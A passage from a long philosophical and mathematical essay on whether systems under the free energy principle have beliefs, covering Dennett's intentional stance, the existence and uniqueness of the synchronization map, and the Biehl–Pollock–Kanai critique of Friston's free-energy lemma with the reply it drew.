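A belief that depends on somebody else's choice may not seem like a belief. A woman who thinks it is raining still thinks so when nobody is interpreting her. An interpreter presumably needs beliefs too, and if those depended on a further interpreter, the series of interpreters would never end.

Robert Nozick put a version of this worry to Dennett. In his example, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement particle by particle. They don't need the intentional stance, so it seems that for them people are not believers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss an objective pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with indefinitely many different movements of her fingers and vocal cords, and the market would respond in the same way to all of them. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but their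 choice doesn't affect how well it predicts behavior.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes a pattern real. He prints several frames of 900 black and white dots, most of them showing five black bars with varying amounts of noise. Anyone can transmit a frame by listing all 900 dots, but if the frame has little noise, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. On his account, a pattern exists if some description of the frame is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description. This deals with the woman in the rain and with the regress, because a pattern of belief can exist without anyone looking for it.

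Virgo and colleagues give the same reply in the 2025 paper, that the observer chooses the interpretation but the patterns in the dynamics that make it possible are a real property of the system. McGregor and colleagues more cautiously study what it means to treat something *as if* it were an agent, and take no position on whether a "true" agent needs anything more.

The reply establishes less for the formal theories than for Dennett. It is an objective fact that the coin counter can be interpreted as believing that heads are likely, but also that it can be interpreted as believing that heads are rare. Dennett would probably assign it neither belief, because anyone who knows the counts can already predict its next state, and talk of belief adds as little as it did with the lectern. Conversely, attributing beliefs to people predicts their behavior very well, but people often violate Bayes'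 rule, so the beliefs that best predict them would fail the consistency test. The two tests therefore don't pick out the same believers, and McGregor and colleagues list the absence of Dennett's predictive requirement as a crucial gap in their work.

Even Dennett's requirement doesn't always single out one interpretation. He imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both predict her reliably, with some mistakes, but they disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. In 1981 he had called such conflicts practically negligible for people because they are so complicated. A thermostat's states could just as well control the water in a tank, but each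 added sense and ability reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until in practice only one interpretation fits.

Some philosophers add a further condition to make belief less dependent on the observer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of belief is justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensations, and probably no single chemical process accounts for all of this behaviour and nothing else. A simple thermostat seems to fail the condition, because one switch explains everything it does. Whether a single mechanism explains a range of behaviour is a fact about the system, though an observer still has to decide which behaviour to group together.

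## Whether the synchronization map exists and is unique

Observers can attach many interpretation maps to the same machine, and the machine's behaviour doesn't determine which one to use. Theorists compute the synchronization map from the steady-state density, but this leaves the observer nothing to choose only if the density determines exactly one map. It does in the three-number example, but some systems with more variables have no map and others have infinitely many.

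### The existence condition

The construction of the map breaks down if two blanket states share an expected internal state but not an expected external one. Da Costa and colleagues prove that nothing else can prevent σ from existing. It exists exactly when, for any two blanket states b and b′,

μ(b) = μ(b′) implies η(b) = η(b′).

For a Gaussian density, one can check this from the precision matrix Π. Let Π_μb be the block that links internal to blanket variables, and Π_ηb the block that links external to blanket variables. A change in the blanket leaves the expected internal state where it was exactly when Π_μb multiplies that change to zero. The set of all such changes is the kernel of Π_μb, and the condition becomes

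ker Π_μb ⊆ ker Π_ηb.

In words, any change in the blanket that makes no difference to the average inside must also make no difference to the average outside.

When the inside, outside and blanket are each a single number, the synchronization map fails to exist only if the internal state is unrelated to the blanket but the external state is related to it. For larger systems, Da Costa and colleagues consider drawing the entries of Π_μb at random from a normal distribution. If there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, then with probability 1 each blanket state has a different expected internal state, so the map exists whatever the outside is like.

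Failure is more likely in a physical system than this suggests. Many couplings there are exactly zero because most parts don't touch, whereas couplings drawn from a normal distribution would almost never be zero. If a blanket variable has no link to any internal variable, changes in it belong to the kernel, however random the remaining couplings are.

### A system with no map

Suppose the blanket has two variables, b₁ and b₂. The internal state responds only to b₁, and the external state is tied only to b₂. Similarly, ice-cream sales might depend only on the temperature, and attendance at the pool only on the school holidays.

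Adding a variable to the three-number example gives such a system. With the variables in the order η, b₂, b₁, μ, the rows of the precision matrix are (2, 1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 2). The blanket condition holds because the entry linking η and μ is zero. The expected internal state is −b₁/2 and the expected external state is −b₂/2.

| b₁ | b₂ | Expected internal state | Expected external state | Estimate from the standard formula |
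|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.92 |

The first two rows have the same expected internal state and different expected external states, so no function can take one to the other.

The last column comes from Da Costa and colleagues' formula for σ. When several blanket states fit an internal state, the formula picks one using the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a standard rule for inverting matrices. It therefore always gives a result, here σ(μ) = −(12/13)μ. Da Costa and colleagues call the result in such cases a "partly degenerate" representation.

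It still carries some information, because b₁ and b₂ are correlated. The average squared gap between the formula's estimate and the expected external state is 0.19, compared with 0.30 for always guessing zero. Using −(2/3)μ instead would reduce the gap to 0.17. The encoded belief also no longer matches the posterior exactly. In the first row of the table, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior is 1, even though the internal state is exactly at its expected value.

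The theory's own standard form has the same structure as this example, so the example can't be dismissed as contrived. Friston and his co-authors describe a canonical partition in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* and again in their 2022 paper. In this partition, two independences hold besides the blanket condition. Internal states are independent of sensory states given the active and external states, and external states are independent of active states given the sensory and internal states. The four-number example meets all these conditions if b₁ is the active state and b₂ the sensory state. For a Gaussian density of this form, a synchronization map given the whole blanket exists only if the external states are independent of the sensory states.

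In the 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing the most likely internal state with the posterior given the sensory states alone. In the four-number example, the expected internal state given b₂ is b₂/3 and the expected external state is −b₂/2, so a map exists, σ(μ) = −(3/2)μ. Leaving out the active state doesn't make the posterior worse, because in the canonical form the active state adds no information about the external state beyond what the sensory state provides.

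However, only some systems qualify. Friston and colleagues note that a system must have more internal states than sensory states, and more active states than sensory states. The example shows why the second requirement matters, since b₂ is related to the internal state only through b₁. If a system has few active variables, many sensory states will go with the same average action, and so with the same average internal state. Da Costa accepts in his thesis that the principle applies straightforwardly only to systems that meet both requirements. The first is plausible for people, because a human brain has far more neurons than the body has receptors. The second is doubtful, at least if light receptors count as sensory states and motor neurons as active states, because people have far more light receptors than motor neurons.

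### Compression

If there are fewer internal variables than blanket variables, some different blanket states must share the same expected internal state. With random couplings, those blanket states will almost certainly have different expected external states. The argument used earlier to prove that the map exists therefore shows that, in this case, it fails to exist with probability 1. Friston avoids this case in his 2019 monograph by assuming more internal than blanket states.

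Compression is common in nervous systems, however. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the pathways from the eye compress the photoreceptors' signal, so many retinal patterns, which they hope are similar, produce the same signal in the visual cortex. A synchronization map can still exist if the pathways discard only differences that are irrelevant to the expected scene.

Suppose two receptors, with states b₁ and b₂, respond to the same lamp, and the lamp's expected brightness given those states is b₁ + b₂. If the expected internal state is also b₁ + b₂, a synchronization map exists, even though the expected internal state preserves only the sum of the two receptor states. If the expected internal state is b₁ + 1.1b₂, no map exists. The blanket states (0, 0) and (1.1, −1) then both give an expected internal state of 0, but the expected brightness is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second.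 An error of 0.1 would hardly matter to an animal. For systems that compress, it is therefore more useful to know how large the errors are, but the lemma shows only whether a map exists.

This also limits Da Costa and colleagues' proposal to test for a map in recordings of real organisms, which relies on the lemma. Couplings estimated from noisy recordings will practically never be exactly zero or exactly proportional to one another. Applied literally, the test will therefore find a map whenever the experimenter recorded at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, and will almost never find one otherwise.

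### Maps that disagree about actual states

Extra internal variables help a map to exist but leave it less fully determined. The requirement σ(μ(b)) = η(b) constrains σ only at expected internal states. If the blanket has one variable and the inside has two, these states form a line in a plane. The actual internal state varies randomly in both directions, so the probability that it lies on this line, where σ is constrained, is zero.

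Suppose the external state and both internal variables each equal the blanket state b plus independent, zero-mean noise. Given b, the expected internal state is (b, b) and the expected external state is b, so the synchronization map σ must take (b, b) to b. Many rules do this, including taking the first internal variable and averaging the two. If b is 1 and the actual internal state is (3, −1), the first rule gives 3 and the second gives 1.

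| Rule for σ | Value at (1, 1) | Value at (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| First internal variable | 1 | 3 |
| Second internal variable | 1 | −1 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the first minus the second | 1 | 7 |

All four rules are correct synchronization maps, but each centres the encoded belief on a different number. Any weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 is also correct, so (3, −1) can encode a belief centred on any number, depending on the weights.

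Da Costa and colleagues assign a belief to every internal state, including those off the line, and in this example their formula gives the average of the two internal variables. But the result depends on the units of measurement. If the second variable is measured in units half as large, the state's coordinates become (3, −2), the expected states become (b, 2b), and the formula becomes (μ₁ + 2μ₂)/5. The same physical state is then assigned a belief centred on −0.2 instead of 1.

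One better rule is to find the blanket state that would make the actual internal state most probable, and use the expected external state given that blanket state. This rule doesn't depend on the units and agrees with σ on the line. But adopting it adds an assumption to the theory, because the blanket and the requirement on σ don't determine which rule to use.

The problems of existence and uniqueness pull in opposite directions, as a comparison of the numbers of variables shows for random couplings.

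| Internal variables compared with blanket variables | Does a map exist? | Does it settle what actual internal states encode? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Almost never | Yes, if it exists |
| Equal | Almost always | Yes |
| More | Almost always | No |

In a footnote to his monograph, Friston assumes the case in the last row. He supposes "for the moment" that σ gives roughly the same result for the actual internal state as for the expected one, so that every internal state encodes a belief. Whether this is reasonable depends on which extension of σ the theorist picks. If the inside had 10,000 variables like the two in the example, the noise in their average would be a hundredth of the noise in any one of them, and an extension that uses the average would nearly always give a belief close to the right one. An extension that uses only the first variable would be as noisy as before.

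*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* gives a stricter answer by attaching beliefs only to the expected internal states. This makes the disagreement between the rules irrelevant, but it leaves the states that the system actually occupies without beliefs.

### Several peaks

Outside the Gaussian case, the mean and the most probable value (the mode) generally differ, so the theorist also has to decide which of them the map should match. Either choice can cause problems.

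An external variable, such as the position of a switch, might nearly always be close to −1 or 1. If −1 is more probable when b is negative and 1 is more probable when b is positive, the most likely external state jumps from −1 to 1 as b passes zero, with a tie at zero. If the most likely internal state is b, then σ exists except at the tie, but it is a step function whose slope is undefined at the jump. If the switch is inside and the outside varies smoothly, there is no map, because two internal modes can't map to a continuous range of external ones.

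Using means instead removes the jump. As b rises through zero, the mean position of the switch moves smoothly from near −1 to near 1. But when b is 0 the mean is 0, a position the switch almost never takes. If the switch is inside the blanket, the theory assigns a belief to an internal state that almost never occurs. If it is outside, a Gaussian belief centred on 0 peaks where the external state almost never is. Da Costa and colleagues suggest fitting a Gaussian around one peak in such cases, but this approximation misses the other peak.

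Millidge and colleagues warn that nonlinear systems can produce distributions with several peaks even when the noise is Gaussian. But they add that a variable summarizing a large environment may be close to Gaussian, because sums of many independent influences tend toward a bell curve. This argument is more persuasive for a pond's temperature than for whether the pond contains a predator.

Friston's argument that the map exists doesn't cover these cases. He writes in his monograph that a smooth map is "assured" because every blanket state has a unique pair of most likely internal and external states. The four-number example has such a pair for every blanket state but still has no map. A unique pair gives one function from blanket states to internal states and another from blanket states to external states. A function from internal to external states also needs the condition in the lemma,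 which Friston and his co-authors supplied two years later. Millidge and colleagues repeat part of the mistake when they write that the map always exists for Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, the standard linear systems with Gaussian noise. One such process has the four-number density as its steady state, so it has no map.

In a 2022 footnote, Friston and colleagues responded to the worry about multiple modes by saying that densities are generally well behaved if one includes generalised coordinates of motion, meaning each variable's velocity, acceleration and so on. Including these can remove some ambiguities. Someone who knows only that a pendulum is at the bottom of its swing can't tell whether it will go left or right next, but can if they also know its velocity. It is less clear how these coordinates would help when the evidence leaves two possibilities open. A motionless shape in the grass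 may be a tiger or a plush toy, and its velocity and acceleration are zero either way.

Millidge and colleagues suggest a different repair, which is to replace the most likely internal state with some other function of the blanket, chosen to be smooth and to preserve as much information as possible about how the internal states are distributed. This might well give a smoother map, but it adds another choice for the modeller, as they acknowledge. They also report that theorists usually obtain σ for nonlinear systems by regression, as Friston did for his simulated particle. A regression returns a curve whether or not a map exists, so the evidence for a map has to come from how closely the data follow the curve.

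### Smoothness and invertibility

Claiming that internal states *follow* external ones over time requires more than the existence of σ. If σ is smooth, multiplying the speed of the most likely internal state by σ's slope gives the speed of the most likely external state. Friston's proof instead derives the internal state's motion from the external state's, which requires dividing by the slope.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, list as a separate assumption that σ is smooth and its slope invertible. The step function from the switch example violates this assumption, as does any σ that maps two internal variables to one external variable. If σ(μ₁, μ₂) is just μ₁, we can work out how μ₁ moves from the motion of the external state, but not how μ₂ moves. Friston uses a generalised inverse, which in this case amounts to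 assuming that μ₂ does not move. According to Millidge and colleagues, this makes the result about free energy approximate instead of exact.

Aguilera and colleagues find that the assumption holds quite widely for linear systems, as long as the relevant blocks of the covariance matrix are invertible. Their main objection is to a later step, which equates two different kinds of average change.

### What a map is evidence of

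The synchronization map exists in many systems because it requires little of their internal states. It is enough for the average internal state to be different for every blanket state. Each average internal state then identifies one blanket state, and the theorist can look up the expected external state for that blanket state. The internal states could simply copy the blanket states, or scramble them with a fixed code.

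A camera stores whatever pattern of light falls on its sensor. If every pattern produces a different stored image, there is a map from stored images to expected scenes. But the camera only preserves the information in the light. The hard part of vision is getting from a flat pattern of light to a scene with objects at various distances, and that step is in the map. The theorist derives the map from the steady-state density, which already contains the relation between scenes and patterns of light.

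Aguilera and colleagues add that the map doesn't require a Markov blanket. If the zeros between the internal and external states in the three-number example's precision matrix are replaced with ones, the blanket condition fails, but the expected internal and external states given b are both −b/3, so σ is still the identity. The blanket does affect how good the belief is. Without it, someone who knows both b and the internal state can predict the external state with a variance of 1/2, compared with 2/3 from b alone, so the posterior given b is no longer the best available belief.

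The existence of a map is weak evidence that a system infers anything, at least when the inside is large enough to keep a full record of the blanket. It would be stronger evidence in a system that compresses. If an animal reduces the signals from millions of receptors to a few internal variables, and those variables still determine the expected position of its prey, this is very unlikely to be chance. Evolution, learning or a designer probably selected what to keep. The theorem about random couplings also predicts that no map will exist in this kind of system.

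Free-energy theorists can accept most of this, because they use "belief" in a sense that allows many systems to have beliefs. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that cognitive systems may differ from simpler ones in how much structure the generative model (the steady-state density) has. But the camera and a person looking at the same street could have equally structured densities, because much of the structure is in the street.

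### The environment as believer

The blanket condition treats internal and external states alike, so one can swap them and build a map from expected external states to expected internal ones. *Sentient Self-Organization* (2017), a paper about coupling two simulated chemical fields across a Markov blanket, acknowledges that the partition is symmetrical in this respect and leaves the fundamental distinction between internal and external states to later papers. Dividing the blanket into sensory and active states doesn't break the symmetry, because organisms affect their surroundings through their active states, which are therefore the environment's sensory states.

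In the three-number example, each side encodes an equally good belief about the other. In larger systems, the environment often encodes a better belief about the organism than the organism does about the environment. The reverse map exists if ker Π_ηb ⊆ ker Π_μb. For random couplings, it exists with probability 1 when there are at least as many external variables as blanket variables. Since an organism's surroundings nearly always contain more variables than its boundary, the environment meets this condition more easily than the organism meets the corresponding one.

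Suppose a bacterium has two receptors, b₁ and b₂, and a single internal variable whose expected value is b₁ + b₂. The pond outside it has two chemical concentrations with expected values b₁ and b₂. There is no map from inside to outside, because the blanket states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an expected internal state of 1 but different expected concentrations. Adding the two concentrations does give a map from outside to inside. By the theory's construction, the pond then encodes exact posterior beliefs about the bacterium, while the bacterium has only a partly degenerate representation of the pond.

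## Whether the belief belongs to the actual internal state or to its average

Where a synchronization map exists, it takes the expected internal state as its input, and a system is hardly ever in that state. In the three-number example, the internal state is within 0.1 of its expected value only about 11 percent of the time. So it matters whether the belief belongs to the system's current internal state or to the average over all the occasions when the blanket is in the same condition. Friston's original argument was about the actual state. He and his colleagues now attach the belief to the average, and the reasons for the change emerged in an exchange with three critics.

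### The 2013 lemma

External states don't directly influence internal ones, so the flow of internal states depends only on internal and blanket states. Yet the steady-state equation describes this flow as a climb up a density that also covers external states. Friston started from this puzzle and wrote that the internal and active states "behave as if they know where they are" among external states that are hidden from them.

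His free-energy lemma was meant to make sense of this. It pairs each internal state μ with a belief q(η | μ), and states that the internal and active states move by descending free energy:

f = −(Γ − Q) ∇F, where F = −ln p(b, μ) + KL[q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | b, μ)]

Here f, Γ, Q and the slope ∇ cover only the internal and active directions. Friston concluded that this descent makes the belief equal to the posterior.

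Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A technical critique of the free energy principle*, break the argument into six steps:

1. Write the flow of the whole system as a climb up the log of its steady-state density.
2. Write the flow of the internal and active states as a climb up the log density of the blanket and internal states alone, using only the slopes in their own directions.
3. Introduce the belief q(η | μ), and write the same flow as a descent on free energy.
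4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3. Free energy has an extra term, the divergence, so the two can agree only if the divergence has zero slope in the internal and active directions.
5. Conclude that the divergence is at its minimum, that this minimum is zero, and that the belief therefore equals the posterior.
6. Interpret the internal states as appearing to have solved a problem of Bayesian inference.

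One reason to doubt the conclusion is that the same internal state can occur with many different blanket states, each with its own posterior. In the three-number example, the expected internal state is −1 when the blanket state is 2, but −1 also occurs fairly often when the blanket state is 0. The posterior is centred on −1 in the first case and on 0 in the second, so a belief that depends only on the internal state can't equal both.

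### A belief that need not exist

Biehl and colleagues reject steps 2, 3 and 5, which leaves step 6 without support.

The critics object to step 2 because Friston left out solenoidal flow terms that can make the motion of an internal state depend on how probability changes in the sensory direction. They construct a system with a blanket in which these terms are not zero. They also point out that Friston had used two definitions of a blanket, one based on which states directly influence which and one based on conditional independence, and they show that neither implies the other.

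Step 3 of Friston's proof describes what would follow if a suitable belief existed, but doesn't show that one does. Biehl and colleagues give a four-variable system in which none exists. The active state fluctuates at random and drives the external state, much as a heater with an unsteady output warms a room. The sensory and internal states fluctuate independently of everything else. Given an active state a, the average external state is a/4.

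The posterior therefore changes whenever the active state does, while q(η | μ) does not, because it depends only on the internal state. So the divergence between them has a slope with respect to the active state. Descent on free energy would push the active state down that slope, but the active state's actual equation of motion contains no such term.

Nobody would expect this system to infer anything, because its inside is cut off from everything, but the critics' algebra applies to linear systems generally. If the flow has the form in step 2, a suitable belief can exist only if the active states carry no information about the outside beyond what the sensory and internal states provide. The canonical partition that Friston and his co-authors later adopted has this property built in.

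Keeping the terms that Friston dropped doesn't make the lemma hold either. In another of the critics' examples, the equation for the active state requires the mean of the belief to fall by 10.6 for each unit that the internal state rises. The equation for the internal state requires the mean to rise by about 0.12, so no belief can satisfy both equations.

### Why a zero slope doesn't mean a zero gap

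Step 5 fails even when a suitable belief exists. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, but a constant function has zero slope everywhere, whatever its value. The lemma has to hold at every point the system visits, so the divergence must have zero slope everywhere in the internal and active directions. It is therefore constant in those directions and has no lowest point for the system to reach.

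Even if the divergence had a minimum, that minimum would be zero only if one of the available beliefs matched the posterior. For example, if every available belief is a bell curve and the posterior has two peaks, even the closest belief differs from the posterior.

The critics illustrate this with a chain of four variables, in the order external, sensory, active, internal, in which each variable is pulled toward its neighbours. Given the blanket, the posterior over the external state is a bell curve with mean s/2 and variance 1, where s is the sensory state. If every internal state encodes the same belief, a bell curve with mean m and variance 1, the divergence between the belief and the posterior is ½(m − s/2)². This doesn't depend on the internal or active state, so its slope in those directions is zero and the lemma holds for any m.

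| Sensory state | Posterior mean | Divergence if m = 0 | Divergence if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 32 |

No upper limit on the divergence exists, because m can be as far from the truth as one likes.

In this system, the lemma leaves little choice but to give every internal state the same belief, though doing so may look like cheating. Suppose one internal state encoded a belief centred on 0 and another a belief centred on 1. The sensory state determines which of the two is closer to the posterior, so the divergence couldn't stay the same for both. Every belief that satisfies the lemma here must therefore have a mean that doesn't depend on the internal state. The zero slope requires a best guess that never changes in this example, although Friston took it as a sign that inference had succeeded.

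Biehl and colleagues also show that the problem remains in generalised coordinates, which Friston and colleagues used in a 2014 version of the argument. They don't object to work that builds agents to minimize free energy. The journal version, *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), leaves open whether the faults can be repaired.

### The reply: inference on average

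Friston, Da Costa and Parr posted a first version of their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, within weeks of the critique and published the final version in August 2021. They write that some of the critics' observations are correct but that none undermines the principle. On step 2, they restrict the theory to systems that meet both definitions of a blanket and in which solenoidal flow doesn't link internal or active states to sensory or external ones.

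They mainly answer that the belief depends on the expected internal state, μ(b). They say the critics' derivations can be discounted for leaving this out, but acknowledge that the 2013 paper did not specify it. Friston had already made the change in his 2019 monograph, where the most likely internal states encode the most likely external ones.

The critics read the 2013 paper correctly, since it defines q as a density parametrized by internal states and doesn't mention averages. Biehl and colleagues accept that their objections to steps 3 to 5 mostly don't apply to the newer version, which they call a different proposal. Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides therefore agree that the lemma fails as stated in 2013. They still disagree about the value of its replacement.

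Later work still replaces the actual internal state with an average or most likely one. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues use the most likely internal and external states for each blanket state. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) tests the blanket condition computationally on spots that form and divide in a simulated chemical reaction. It requires a smooth map between the expected internal and expected external states for the inside to count as inferring.

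When the belief is defined through the synchronization map, the conclusion of step 5 is true at the expected internal state. In the three-number example, the divergence is (μ + b/2)², which is zero only at the expected internal state, μ = −b/2.

The new version still doesn't imply the original lemma for actual states. Without solenoidal flow, the internal state drifts toward its expected value at a rate set by the slope of −ln p(b, μ), which in the internal direction is the slope of (μ + b/2)². Free energy adds the divergence, which is also (μ + b/2)², so its slope is twice as steep. The internal state therefore moves in the same direction as it would by descending the free energy gradient, but at half the speed. The speeds match only at the expected internal state, where both slopes are zero.

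### Averaged brain responses

Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that, on their version, the interpretation as Bayesian inference "emerges only in expectation—or on average". They regard this as unremarkable, because neuroscientists routinely rely on averages. To find out how the brain responds to a flash, an experimenter presents the flash many times and averages the scalp voltage recorded after each one. Activity unrelated to the flash tends to cancel, which leaves a characteristic wave called an event-related potential. Da Costa and colleagues make the same comparison and extend it to methods that average the segments of a recording around each of a neuron's spikes.

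The analogy is a good defence of using averages to study what a brain encodes. In the three-number example, the divergence between the encoded belief and the posterior averages 0.5 for a single internal state. If an experimenter could hold the blanket fixed and average 100 independent internal states, the divergence would fall to 0.005, and the average would give an almost perfect reading of the posterior.

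But the animal has only the one response it is producing now, not the experimenter's 100 recordings. A tennis player returning a serve can use only her brain's response to that serve, not its average response to a hundred identical ones. The need to average also shows that single responses differ a good deal from the mean, although some of the variation at the scalp comes from the recording equipment and from brain activity unrelated to the stimulus.

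In a single run simulated by Da Costa and colleagues, the system starts in an improbable blanket state, with its internal state close to the expected one. Solenoidal flow then carries the internal state away from the expected one, into a region where the encoded belief is inaccurate, and the belief becomes accurate again only as the system settles. They note that the same flow makes the system settle faster, but the belief is poor just after the surprise, when an animal would presumably most need a good one.

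### Exact inference, or approximately approximate inference

The critics' other result, that the gap between belief and posterior has no upper limit, has a separate answer, which relies on the distinction between approximate and exact inference. In approximate inference, the theorist chooses a form for the belief, such as a bell curve. In exact inference, the theorist stipulates that μ(b) encodes the posterior, so the gap is zero by definition.

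For the approximate case, Friston, Da Costa and Parr say that the size of the gap does not matter. Free energy is the improbability of the system's own states plus the gap. Adding a constant to a function leaves its slopes unchanged, so if the gap is the same everywhere, a system that descends free energy also descends improbability. They also say that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They explain that anyone able to compute the gap could compute the improbability directly, and wouldn't need free energy.

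The gap can vary with the blanket state. Suppose the encoded belief always has the right mean and a variance of 0.5, but the true posterior has a variance of 0.5 when the blanket state is 0 and a variance of 2 when the blanket state is 2. The divergence is then zero in the first case and 0.32 in the second, where the belief is overconfident.

The gap can also be constant when every encoded belief is badly wrong. In the three-number example, suppose a theorist adds 3 to the mean of every encoded belief. At the expected internal state, the divergence from the posterior is now 9 for every blanket state. This meets the reply's only requirement for the gap, that it be constant along the expected internal states, yet each belief is more than four standard deviations from the truth. Requiring the gap to stay constant when the internal state moves and the blanket is held fixed would exclude these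 beliefs. But it would also bring back the 2013 requirement, which in the critics' chain allows only a best guess that never changes.

The argument from constant gaps therefore shows when two descriptions of a motion coincide, and has no bearing on whether the beliefs are any good. Friston, Da Costa and Parr write that the principle claims only that one can always read systems that settle into a steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that these systems minimize variational free energy. Without a limit on the approximation error, it is hard to see what could count against this claim.

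### What the interior adds

In the final version of their critique, which appeared after the first version of the reply, Biehl and colleagues raise a different objection, that the expected internal state is strictly a function of the blanket. Anyone who knows b and the system's long-run statistics can calculate μ(b) without observing the actual internal state.

They support this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If one variable influences a second, and a third depends only on the second, then the third can't carry more information about the first than the second does. A photocopy of a letter, for example, can't reveal more about the letter's author than the letter does. The expected internal state depends only on the blanket, so the actual internal state, the blanket and the expected internal state form such a chain. The blanket therefore carries at least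 as much information about the encoded belief as the actual internal state does. The critics conclude that it isn't clear why one should say that the internal states, rather than the blanket states, encode the belief.

In the three-number example, the mean of the encoded belief is −b/2, so the blanket state determines it completely. A scientist who examined only the actual internal state could not tell what the system is supposed to believe, because knowing that state still leaves two thirds of the original variance in the mean.

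The inequality also limits how much information the expected internal state can carry about the external state. The blanket state shares about 0.20 nats of mutual information with the external state. The expected internal state shares the same amount, because it is the blanket state in different units, while the actual internal state shares 0.06 nats.

A defender can fairly answer that, by the definition of a Markov blanket, no interior could add to the information the blanket carries about the present external state. The inequality also applies to a pocket calculator, whose display never contains more information than the keys its user pressed. People still say that the calculator works out the answer, because it puts the information into a more useful form. So the fact that the interior adds no information is not a reason to deny that it infers.

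The critics' point is harder to answer on the question of which physical thing does the encoding. The calculator's display is an actual state of the calculator, whereas the expected internal state is an average that the system may never be in. A fair die's average roll of 3.5 is a real property of the die, but no player ever moves 3.5 squares. Similarly, active states respond to the actual internal state. If a belief is supposed to help explain what a system does next, it has to belong to that state, or at least to something close to it.

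Biehl and colleagues add that the actual internal state need not be close to its most likely value. It will stay near that value most of the time only if its distribution, given the blanket, has a single sharp peak.

### Reading the world from the actual state

How much accuracy we lose by estimating the external state from the actual internal state, rather than from its average, depends on the noise. We can calculate this loss for the three-number example, using average squared error as the measure.

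Estimating the external state η from the expected internal state gives −b/2, with a mean squared error equal to the posterior variance, 0.5. Applying the same map to the actual internal state gives the estimate μ, because the map is the identity. Its mean squared error, the average of (η − μ)², is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, or 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 1. Always guessing the long-run average, zero, gives an error of 0.75.

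| Basis of the estimate | Estimate | Variance of the belief | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected internal state, through the map | −b/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Actual internal state, through the map | μ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Actual internal state, calibrated | μ/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

So an observer who reads the actual internal state through the synchronization map does worse than one who never looks at the system. The beliefs are also overconfident. Their variance is 0.5 while the true squared error is 1, so a 90 percent interval contains the external state only about 76 percent of the time.

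The actual internal state carries some information about the external state, and the last row shows how to extract it. The internal state μ has a variance of 0.75, of which 0.5 is noise and 0.25 reflects changes in the blanket. Since that 0.25 is a third of the variance, the best estimate of the external state is μ/3. A belief with this mean and a variance of 2/3 is the true posterior for someone whose only evidence is the internal state. It is correctly calibrated, but only slightly more precise than a belief formed without observing the system.

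But this calibrated reading differs from the synchronization map. When the blanket state is 2, the expected internal state is −1, which the calibrated reading maps to −1/3 and the synchronization map must map to −1. The calibrated reading also breaks the link with free energy, because the internal state that minimizes the calibrated belief's divergence from p(η | b) is −3, far from the expected −1. In a noisy system, a theorist needs one map for beliefs that suit the actual internal state and another for beliefs that match the posterior given the blanket at the expected internal state.

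Less internal noise would bring them together. Suppose the expected internal state stays at −b/2, but the variance around it shrinks.

| Variance of the internal noise | Error through the map | Calibrated estimate | Error of the calibrated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 μ | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 μ | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.71 μ | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.96 μ | 0.51 |

Applying the map to the actual internal state is better than ignoring that state when the noise variance is below 0.25, the variance of the expected external state. In other systems with a blanket and a map, it is likewise better when the noise, converted to external units, varies less than the expected external state.

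In some systems, it makes no practical difference whether the belief belongs to the actual internal state or to its average. Friston, Da Costa and Parr use the example of a mercury thermometer, where the air temperature is the external state and the height of the column is the internal one. They define the thermometer's belief through the expected height, but the actual height hardly varies at a given temperature, so a single reading is enough in practice.

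For brains, the answer depends on how much noise the neurons share. An average over many neurons, unlike an average over many trials, exists at a single moment and can influence what the animal does. Averaging over enough neurons removes nearly all of their independent noise, but not the noise they share. Suppose each of 10,000 neurons were as noisy as the internal state in the example, with a correlation of 0.1 between the noise in any two. The variance of their average would be about 0.05, and the error through the map would be 0.55. That is close enough to 0.5 for the population's actual state to carry the belief fairly well, if the rest of the brain responds to the average.

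## Whether the system's changes over time are Bayesian updates

A population of neurons could carry an accurate belief at every moment without ever updating it. Suppose someone films a system and its surroundings, then shuffles the frames. Each frame still pairs the same internal state with the same external state, so the steady-state density, the synchronization map and the encoded beliefs are unchanged. But in the shuffled film, the beliefs no longer change in response to earlier evidence. Da Costa and colleagues build the map from the density alone, and they point out that very different processes can share a density, including some with no randomness. The density therefore doesn't determine whether a system updates its beliefs, because that depends on how the system changes over time.

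In variational inference, a statistician improves an estimate by moving it down the slope of free energy. Free-energy theorists argue that a system's expected internal state moves in the same way, so the system behaves as if it were carrying out the statistician's procedure. Aguilera and colleagues object that this argument confuses two averages.

### Two averages

The three-number example shows the difference. With Γ = 1 and no solenoidal flow, its equations of motion are:

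- dη/dt = −2η − b + noise
- db/dt = −η − 2b − μ + noise
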